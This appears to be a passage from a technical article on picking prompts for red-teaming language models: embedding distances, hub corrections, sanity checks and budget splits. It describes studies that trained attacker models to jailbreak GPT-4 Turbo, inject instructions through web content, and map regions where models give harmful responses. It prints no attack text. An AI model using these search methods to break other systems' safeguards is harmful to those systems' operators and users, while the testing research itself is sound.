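- An autoencoder learns to compress ordinary texts' vectors and rebuild them, and gives a high score to any vector it rebuilds badly.
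- Deep SVDD learns to map ordinary texts into a small ball, and scores a text by its distance from the centre.
- DPAD learns a compact space in which ordinary texts lie close together, then measures neighbour distances there.

The results below are the chance that a random unusual text scores higher than a random ordinary one, averaged over the 12 datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | With the best embedding for each dataset | Average over all embeddings |
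|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbour distance | 90.7% | 77.7% |
| Autoencoder | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Local outlier factor | 88.2% | 78.3% |
| DPAD | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Isolation forest | 80.5% | 68.0% |

Neighbour distance was as good as the neural methods when each used its best embedding, and close to the best of them on average. With GloVe, an older system that represents each text with only 300 numbers, it scored 68%, which is below its average over all embeddings. Newer models may represent meaning better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, but it does show that neighbour distance can work with 4,096 coordinates.

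The choice of embedding mattered much more than the choice of method. For spam text messages, neighbour distance scored 33% with BERT, worse than guessing, and 95% with the best embedding. Xiao and Fan could identify the best embedding for each dataset because they had labels. The average column is a more realistic guide for a red team with an unlabelled pool.

Neighbour distance was also better at detecting a change of subject than a change of attitude. With positive film reviews as the ordinary texts and negative ones as the unusual texts, the best embedding scored only 73%. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and Fan gave language models 100 ordinary examples and asked them to score the texts directly. Mistral-7B scored 73% on film reviews this way, against 55% for neighbour distances computed from a version of the same model. Over all 12 datasets, however, neighbour distances did better, with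 79% against 56% for direct scoring. Prompts that have a familiar subject but an unfamiliar intention may therefore be hard to find by distance.

The benchmark was easier than a red team's task in other ways. Its reference sets contained only ordinary texts, whereas a candidate pool scored against itself also contains unusual ones. The benchmark's unusual texts were whole categories that made up 12% to 63% of the test sets, while a red team may be looking for a handful of prompts with little in common.

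### Unit length and centring

Scaling vectors to length 1 is the remedy with the strongest evidence. Sun and colleagues attribute its large benefit on ImageNet to familiar images having longer vectors, which lie far apart from one another when unscaled.

Differences in vector length can reverse a ranking by distance. For example, two familiar images might have vectors of length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, which puts them 10 apart. An unfamiliar image with a vector of length 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 to one of them is 9.8 away from it, so the unfamiliar image looks slightly less isolated than the familiar ones. After scaling to unit length, the familiar images are 1.00 apart and the unfamiliar one is 1.26 away.

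Centring means subtracting the average vector from every embedding. On its own, this does not change Euclidean distances, because every point moves by the same amount. The distances change only if the team then rescales the vectors to length 1. Centring before rescaling removes the direction that all the texts share, so the angles between vectors reflect how the texts differ. The team should compute the average from the reference set and subtract that same vector from the candidates.

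### Whitening and projection

Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. This stops a few directions from dominating, but it also enlarges directions that contain mostly noise. In the earlier example with five dominant coordinates, whitening would give all 768 equal weight and reduce the relative spread from 23% to 2.6%. That helps if the five coordinates reflect formatting but does serious harm if they reflect meaning. Whitening also needs more reference texts than there are coordinates, preferably many times more, or the estimated variances will be unreliable. Lopez Fune recommends both whitening and removing dominant directions, but the supporting experiments used only synthetic data.

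Projection reduces the number of coordinates. The usual method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This is risky in a search for rare prompts, which are too few to add much to the variance. If ten prompts in a pool of 50,000 lie 20 units from the mean along some direction, they add only about 0.08 to the variance in that direction (0.0002 × 400), so a projection could easily discard the one direction that sets them apart.

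Xiao and Fan's results also give some reason for caution, because DPAD, which measures neighbour distances in a smaller learned space, did worse than neighbour distances in the original space. They also tested a score that measures how much of a text's vector lies outside the main directions found by principal component analysis. With the best embeddings it reached 86%, so the discarded part can contain useful information about unusual texts. A team that projects its vectors for speed could use this as a second score.

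### Local scaling can erase the isolation score

Local scaling methods reduce hubs by adjusting each distance according to how crowded its two endpoints are. One version, NICDM, replaces the distance between points i and j with

new distance = d(i, j) × μ̄ / √(μᵢ × μⱼ)

where μᵢ is the mean distance from point i to its nearest neighbours and μ̄ is the average of these means over all points. Distances become longer around crowded points and shorter around isolated ones. ICDM repeats the adjustment until the mean neighbour distances are almost equal. In the comparison by Salvy and colleagues, NICDM reduced the average share of antihubs from 20% to 3%, and ICDM reduced it to practically zero. ICDM gave the best results in all 17 cases.

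This correction is good for search, but it removes the differences in density that a red team wants to measure. Salvy and colleagues prove that when ICDM has finished, the estimated density is the same at every point. After ten rounds, every point's mean neighbour distance was within 0.17% of the average. Differences that small would not be a useful way to rank prompts by rarity.

Even one round of NICDM has a large effect. Among the ten points on a line, with k = 2, the point at 6.2 has a mean neighbour distance of 3.5, while the point at 10.1 has a mean of 0.10. The first is therefore 35 times as isolated as the second before the round, but only twice as isolated after it.

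A possible compromise is to choose each prompt's neighbours using the adjusted distances and score the prompt using the original ones. Hubs would then appear in fewer neighbour lists, and isolated prompts would keep their high scores. This combination still needs testing on prompts, and it may not produce better neighbours. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that correcting stored embeddings for hubs either made retrieval much less accurate or gave only limited protection.

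Salvy and colleagues developed a method for judging whether computer-generated images resemble real ones. To stop the correction from pulling unrealistic images towards the real set, they compare the scaling factor that a new image would need with the average factor of its real neighbours. If the relative gap exceeds the 95th percentile of the gaps among real images, they classify the new image as outside the real data. A red team could apply the same rule to prompts and select those it rejects.

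The rule needs two neighbourhood sizes, one about ten times the other. At some combinations of dimension, sample size and k, a point in an empty region can be as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, and using a single size would miss it. With both a filter and the correction, the quality scores agreed better with human judgements, and the correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.95 for one collection of small images. These tests scored how realistic images look, which is different from ranking rare prompts.

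### Checks to run before trusting a ranking

A team can estimate the intrinsic dimension from distances it has already computed. If density is roughly even around a point, doubling k multiplies r_k by 2^(1/d), so

d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r_2k / r_k)

If r_20 is typically 7% larger than r_10, the intrinsic dimension is about 10. If it is only 1.4% larger, the dimension is about 50, and differences in r_k between prompts are more likely to be small and unstable. Near-duplicates distort this estimate, so the team should remove them first.

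The next check is to count how many neighbour lists each reference text appears in. If appearances were random, the share of texts in no list would be about e^(−k), or 0.7% for k = 5. A share of 10% or 20% indicates hubs. Munyampirwa and colleagues and Nielsen and colleagues both summarise these counts by their skewness:

skewness = average of ((N − k) / s)³

where N is the number of lists that include a text and s is the standard deviation of N. (This version applies when the reference set is the pool, since the average of N is then exactly k.) A symmetric distribution gives 0, and Nielsen and colleagues regard 3 as already high. The team should also read the ten or twenty texts with the highest counts. If they are fragments, boilerplate or strings of symbols, it can delete them from the reference set and compute the scores again.

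Dividing the variance of each coordinate by the total variance shows whether a few coordinates dominate. If they do, removing them, scaling the vectors to length 1 again and repeating the selection shows how much the result depends on them. If the selection changes a lot, sorting the prompts by one of these coordinates and reading both ends of the list is often enough to tell whether it reflects meaning or formatting.

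Lopez Fune suggests testing stability by moving the vectors slightly and comparing neighbour lists before and after. The score is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share eight neighbours score 8/12, or 67%. For prompts, a more realistic test is to change the text in ways that should not matter, such as adding a space or correcting a spelling mistake, and embed it again. If a prompt drops out of the top 1% because of an extra space, its rank was probably due to chance.

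It also helps to compare the isolation ranking with two simpler ones, by distance from the centroid and by text length. In the Gaussian example, ranking points by neighbour distance would have given almost the same order as ranking them by distance from the centre. If that happens with real prompts, the neighbour search has added little, and the team may be selecting unusually short or long texts.

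Finally, the team can add about twenty prompts that it knows to be unusual, each of a different kind, and see where they rank. These should resemble what the team hopes to find, because prompts on a strange subject are much easier to detect than prompts with a new intention on a familiar subject. If most of them rank near the middle, the team should try a different encoder before a different k, because the embedding mattered so much in Xiao and Fan's tests. If no encoder brings them near the top, the team should spend its budget on a random sample or on quotas for each category.

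## Whether an isolated prompt is a useful test

A ranking can be stable and free of hubs and still put poor tests at the top. The case for running isolated prompts first depends on three claims:

1. Isolated prompts differ from others in ways that affect whether the target behaves safely.
2. Developers have trained and tested the target less on prompts of this kind.
3. The target therefore fails on them more often, or fails in ways that nobody has seen before.

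The third claim may be false even if the first two are true. Training on common prompts can carry over to unusual ones, and a model can fail on a kind of request it receives every day.

### Different in what way?

A red team usually wants a new way to get the target to do what it should refuse, but a prompt can be isolated because it is very short, in an uncommon language, full of garbled characters, or about a subject that nothing else in the pool mentions. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 attacks in English and one request in Welsh for a bread recipe. Unless the encoder places translations close together, the recipe request will probably rank among the most isolated prompts.

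A team can deal with two of these causes by filtering out gibberish and comparing prompts of similar length, as researchers do with attacker models. It can deal with language by ranking each language's prompts separately. Subject matter is harder to control for, and the Text-ADBench results showed that distances are especially sensitive to it.

### Removing the goal from the embedding

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to ignore differences in subject. Their attacker model, developed at OpenAI, made several attempts at each harmful goal and earned a reward for making each attempt different from the earlier ones. Attacks with different goals still tended to follow the same pattern. The team therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and compared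 only what was left, which they call style:

1. Embed a plain example attack for every goal in the training batch.
2. Find a set of directions, all at right angles, from which these embeddings can be built.
3. Subtract from each new attack's embedding its component along every one of those directions.
4. Set the reward to 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the remainder and the remainders of earlier attempts.

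The reward is therefore the cosine distance to the nearest earlier attempt, with k = 1, measured on style alone. When there is only one goal direction g, with length 1, the subtraction is

style(x) = x − (x·g) g

In two dimensions, let g be (1, 0), so that the horizontal coordinate reflects the goal and the vertical one reflects style. The attacker has already written attack A, at (0.8, 0.6). Attack B, at (−0.8, 0.6), uses the same style for a different goal. Attack C, at (0.8, −0.6), has the same goal as A and a different style. For A, x·g is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.6). The rewards for B and C are:

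| New attack | Cosine with A, full embedding | Reward, full embedding | Style part | Cosine with A, style only | Reward, style only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: new goal, same style | −0.28 | 1.28 | (0, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| C: same goal, new style | 0.28 | 0.72 | (0, −0.6) | −1 | 2 |

With the full embedding, B earns more than C even though only its goal is new. With style alone, B earns nothing. (The style cosines are exactly 1 and −1 because two dimensions leave only one style direction. A real embedding leaves many, and most values fall in between.)

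In the main jailbreaking experiment, the target was GPT-4 Turbo and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. Beutel and colleagues trained three versions of each attacker:

| Attacker's diversity reward | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Difference in the full embedding | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Difference in style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

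The style reward increased style diversity here and in a second experiment, on instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The attackers often did not follow their assigned goals. A moderation model classified most of the responses as unsafe, but only 3% of the attacks from training over several attempts achieved the assigned goal. Beutel and colleagues also had to penalise long attacks, because an attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

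A red team could apply the same projection to a fixed pool before searching for neighbours, although this use is untested. The team should keep the list of goals short, because each goal can remove one more direction from the embedding. With 768 sufficiently varied goals, the projection would remove everything from a 768-number embedding. It also removes the style of the plain example attacks.

### When distances miss what the embedding contains

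Sometimes the embedding contains the relevant difference but distances do not reflect it. In the skin-image study where neighbour distances did worse than chance, Tran also trained three ordinary classifiers on the same vectors to separate the familiar and unfamiliar collections. Given one image from each collection, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 41% for neighbour distance at k = 10. Five other standard scores, two of which used the original model's outputs, did so 39% to 45% of the time.

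The information was present, but it did not make the unfamiliar images more distant. In all 13 versions of the encoder, the unfamiliar images were typically closer to the centres of the familiar classes than new images from those classes were.

This case was hard because the encoder's training had pushed the two collections together. With one conventional encoder, distance scores averaged 83% and the classifiers reached at least 98%. But that encoder also had a different architecture and much longer vectors, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the failure came from the training.

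A text encoder trained to put paraphrases close together learns to ignore differences in wording, but the wording may be what makes a tactic new. A team with labelled past attacks can check for this by training a simple classifier to recognise one tactic from the embeddings, then removing the prompts that use that tactic from the reference set and seeing whether they look isolated. If the classifier recognises the tactic but the prompts don't look isolated, the team can measure distance along the directions the classifier uses. If both methods fail, the team should try another encoder.

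### What the target has already seen

A red team can rarely check how well training covered a prompt, because it seldom has the training data. Testers of image classifiers often do, and they developed a measure called surprise adequacy for this purpose. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, describes two versions. One estimates how likely the classifier was to have seen a similar input in training. The other measures the distance between the network's internal activations for the new input and for the training data. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) point out in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* that testers have used such scores to find inputs that the training data represented poorly.

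The measure was designed around the idea that a good test should be "sufficiently but not overly surprising". An isolation ranking has no such upper limit, so the most extreme prompts always come first.

A candidate pool is a poor substitute for training data in judging whether a prompt is novel. A prompt that an attacker model wrote only once may have thousands of close variants on the web, and the developers may have trained the target to refuse it. Distance to past tests is better evidence of novelty because the team knows which tests it has run. But that distance shows only that a prompt is untested, not that it will cause a failure.

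### Does surprise predict failure?

Li and colleagues included six surprise-based methods when they compared ways of ordering inputs for classifiers. They scored each order by how early the misclassified inputs appeared:

score = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N)

where N is the number of inputs and M is the number of failures. If ten inputs include two failures, in first and third place, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 85%. A random order averages 50%.

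Across six image and text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an attacked version, the surprise-based methods scored between 49% and 61%. A much simpler method, which starts with the inputs where the classifier's top two classes have the closest probabilities, scored 77% to 91% on the clean data. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found little correlation between such measures and faults.

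Li and colleagues divided the surprise scores into bands and chose inputs to cover as many bands as possible, instead of taking the most surprising first. Their results therefore do not directly test ranking by isolation, but they do show that spreading tests across levels of surprise is little better than choosing at random.

Variety within a test set has more support as a criterion than the isolation of individual tests. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared measures of test sets on four datasets and five classifiers. Measures of how many internal states a set activated had no correlation with faults. Geometric diversity, which reflects how widely a set's feature vectors spread out, correlated with faults far better. This favours methods like farthest-first selection over picking the most isolated inputs individually.

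### Atypical inputs and ambiguous inputs

DuFP, the method that Li and colleagues developed, does use isolation, but gives it a minor role. It takes the vectors from the classifier's second-to-last layer, estimates the k-nearest-neighbour density of each class around an input, and computes two scores:

atypicality = 1 / (density of the predicted class)

ambiguity = (probability of the strongest rival class) / (probability of the predicted class)

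If the classes are equally large, ambiguity simplifies to (r_predicted / r_rival)^d, where the two distances are from the input to its k-th neighbour in each class. Three inputs in two dimensions show why DuFP needs both scores:

| Input | r_predicted | r_rival | Ambiguity | Atypicality, relative to the first input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Near a class boundary | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 1 |
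| Isolated | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.25 | 16 |

Only the boundary input scores higher than the ordinary one on ambiguity, and only the isolated input does on atypicality. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and by default weights ambiguity at 80% and atypicality at 20%. The combined scores are 0 for the ordinary input, 0.8 for the boundary input and 0.2 for the isolated one.

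Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods, 22 of which could rank a complete set of inputs. DuFP ranked the inputs best in 14 of 18 cases and second best in the other four. Combining the atypicality and ambiguity scores generally worked better than using either alone, and ambiguity contributed more. For ImageNet-100, the best weight for atypicality was only 1%. In these classifiers, closeness to a decision boundary was evidently a better guide to failure than isolation.

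A chat model has no predicted class, so the nearest equivalent to a class boundary may be the border between refusing and complying. A prompt that the target refuses on some attempts and answers on others is close to that border, even if hundreds of similar prompts surround it. A team could look for such prompts by finding candidates about as close to past failures as to past refusals. Whether this works on chat models is an open question.

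### Failures in crowded regions

Adaptive random testing, the family of methods that Yoon and colleagues adapted for prompt templates, assumes that failures form continuous regions. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so it makes sense to look elsewhere. But a large region of failures can contain many candidates, which will have close neighbours and low isolation scores.

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, mapped such regions in three language models. They scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on two features of how it framed its request, and these scores placed it on a 25-by-25 grid. An evolutionary search filled the grid by altering earlier prompts, and each cell kept the prompt that had drawn the most harmful response so far. A cell counted as a failure if two judge models gave that response a harm score above 0.5.

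| Model | Cells filled, out of 625 | Failure cells | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

Failures formed one nearly unbroken region in Llama-3-8B and patches mixed with safe cells in GPT-OSS-20B. Each cell shows only its worst prompt, so the percentages are not failure rates. The grid also measures two chosen features rather than density in an embedding space, so it does not show how crowded the failing prompts would be in a pool. Still, the grid makes it less likely that failures are mostly scattered, unusual points.

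Isolated prompts could fail more often than others and still account for few of the failures. Suppose a pool contains 500 isolated prompts, of which 12% fail, and 9,500 others, of which 4% fail. That makes 60 failures among the isolated prompts and 380 among the rest. Running 500 prompts chosen at random from the pool would find about 22 failures, so running the isolated ones is better for a single round. But a team that ran only isolated prompts would miss 86% of the failures.

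Testing for isolated prompts can miss attacks that resemble ordinary requests. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* that the hardest anomalies to find are rare ones hidden among normal data, and that these make up more of what remains as people deal with the obvious ones. Distance-based methods suit anomalies in the extreme tails. To find hidden ones, Grosso and colleagues look for small regions where the new data are more concentrated than expected from an anomaly-free reference set. A red team could likewise compare the density of its candidates with that of ordinary traffic, and read the prompts in regions where candidates are unexpectedly common.

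Tava found that successful attacks tend to lie near one another, so known failures are another reason to return to crowded areas. Yoon and colleagues proposed leaving failed tests out of the reference set. With Sentence-BERT distances, this revealed failures earlier on 28 of their 46 tasks.

### Measuring coverage inside the target

If distance between texts includes too many irrelevant differences, a team can measure differences inside the target instead. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, do this with a set of coverage criteria, which score how much of the target's safety-related behaviour a set of prompts exercises. They run about 100 harmful prompts through the target, record its internal vectors, and find the 64 directions in which those vectors vary most. The activation of direction v_j by a new prompt x is

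activation = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the target's internal vector for the prompt and μ is the average over the initial harmful prompts.

Three of the six criteria measure directions one at a time. They are the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly, the share that are among the two strongest for some prompt, and the range of activation levels that the prompts reach. The other three measure combinations of directions. They are how many of the 32 clusters the prompts reach, how many pairs of directions are active together, and how many clusters include at least one prompt far from the centre.

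Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to two sets of harmful prompts and recorded the average increase in coverage. They compared their criteria with older ones based on the activation of individual neurons:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Reworded copies | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
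| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Successful attacks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Neuron coverage rose most when the new prompts were benign, because benign prompts were unlike the harmful ones and so activated new neurons. A bread recipe can look isolated among attack prompts for the same reason.

The criteria also helped select prompts. Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts with an equal number of benign and reworded ones, then ranked batches by how much coverage each would add. A random order would score about 0.50. The RACC criteria averaged 0.65 on SorryBench and 0.61 on ORBench, while neuron coverage did worse than random, scoring 0.34 and 0.40.

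RACC needs access to the target's internal vectors, which outside testers of a closed model do not have. The experiments used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from older families such as Llama 2. The choice of initial prompts also limits what the criteria can recognise. Coverage was 25% lower when the test prompts and initial prompts came from entirely different harm categories than when the categories matched. A new kind of harm may therefore add little to the coverage score, though an isolation score might still pick it out.

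### The closest comparison with random selection

No published study seems to have compared the safety failures found by isolated and random prompts on a current chat model, with equal budgets. The closest, *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026), studied AI agents doing ordinary work. It tested ways of selecting tasks from ten benchmarks that cover programming, web browsing and other skills. It used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark to work out which failures each selection would have found, rather than running the agents again.

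One method embedded the task descriptions, reduced the vectors to ten dimensions and applied farthest-first selection. When it selected 20% of the tasks, the median number of failures it found was higher than with random selection on five benchmarks, lower on four and the same on one. A similar method that compared word frequencies instead of embeddings found fewer failures than random selection on nine of the ten benchmarks.

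These are the median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from which each method chose 100:

| Selection method | Failures found | Cost of running the tasks | Failures per $100 | Error in the estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | $45 | 61 | 3.3 points |
| Farthest-first, embeddings | 27.4 | $46 | 60 | 2.1 points |
| Farthest-first, word frequencies | 22.7 | $41 | 55 | 5.8 points |
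| Longest descriptions first | 34.0 | $59 | 58 | 8.2 points |
| Hardest first, rated by a language model | 53.0 | $80 | 66 | 25.8 points |

Tasks that a language model rated as difficult produced almost twice as many failures as randomly selected tasks. They cost more to run, so the advantage per dollar was small. Producing the ratings cost another $8, which cancels the advantage if a team tests only one agent, but the team can reuse the ratings for other agents. The best method may therefore depend on whether "equal budget" means an equal number of tests or equal spending.

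Farthest-first selection on embeddings estimated the success rate better than random selection did for all 13 agents. It seems to have worked more like an evenly spread sample than a search for failures. This may be partly because the embeddings were reduced to ten dimensions with UMAP, which tends to even out differences in density. A search in the original embedding space might have favoured isolated tasks more strongly.

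These agents failed by not completing a task, which is different from giving a harmful response. Yoon and colleagues, who ran their prompt-template experiments on GPT-4o models, also measured wrong answers. Across all the tasks, Sentence-BERT distances gave no statistically significant improvement over random order.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A team could run a pool of perhaps 20,000 prompts once and store the results. It could then simulate any selection method on the stored results, as Asgari and colleagues did, and repeat the random draws hundreds of times without running the target again. The pool should contain no near-duplicates or gibberish, and the team should fix the encoder, k and the reference set before looking at any responses. Because a chat model can respond differently each time, running each prompt several times would show how often the target fails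 on it.

The experiment needs at least four selections with the same number of prompts:

- the most isolated prompts;
- a farthest-first selection;
- random prompts;
- random prompts with the same mix of lengths, languages and subjects as the isolated ones.

The matched sample is essential because long tasks failed more often than average on several of Asgari and colleagues' benchmarks. If isolated prompts also tend to be long, they could look like good tests only because of their length. If they have an advantage over ordinary random prompts but not over matched ones, the team could select by length or language and skip the neighbour search.

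The judge should not know how the team selected each prompt. People should sort the failures into types without using the embeddings. Clustering failures with the same encoder that selected the prompts would favour the isolated ones, because distant prompts are more likely to fall into separate clusters. The main results would be the number of failures, distinct failure types, and types that only one method found, each reported per prompt and per dollar.

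Each selection needs about 550 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 4% and 8%. The team should repeat the experiment with a second encoder and with targets of different strength. In Sorokin and colleagues' tests of STELLAR, random sampling found as wide a variety of failures as a directed search mainly on weaker models, while the directed search found the most kinds of failure on GPT-5-Chat.

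### Dividing a budget

Until someone runs this experiment, a red team should not use all its test runs on isolated prompts. With 500 runs, it might start with 200 isolated prompts, 150 from crowded regions and 150 chosen at random. No study supports these exact proportions, but each group makes up for a weakness in the others.

The random prompts give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for the whole pool. If none of the 150 fails, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 2%. The random prompts also show whether isolated prompts are worth their share of the budget. The team should draw the random sample first, from the complete pool, because a sample drawn after the isolated prompts are removed would estimate the failure rate for only the remaining prompts. A prompt that appears in more than one part needs only one set of runs.

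The team can cluster the prompts in the crowded regions and choose some from each cluster at random. *FailureScope* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing weaknesses in language models, gives every cluster at least three tests and then divides the rest in proportion to cluster size. With 25 clusters, the minimum alone would take up 75 runs. Three tests can reliably expose only clusters that fail often, because even a cluster with a 63% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing all three. The team should therefore save some of these runs for clusters that contain known failures or resemble common user requests.

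Results from the first round can guide the second. Suppose 24 of the 200 isolated prompts fail (12%), compared with 6 of the 150 random ones (4%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.5. That is a good reason to run more isolated prompts, but the team should read the failures before changing the split. If the 24 are all versions of one fault and the 6 are all different, the random prompts have exposed more distinct faults.
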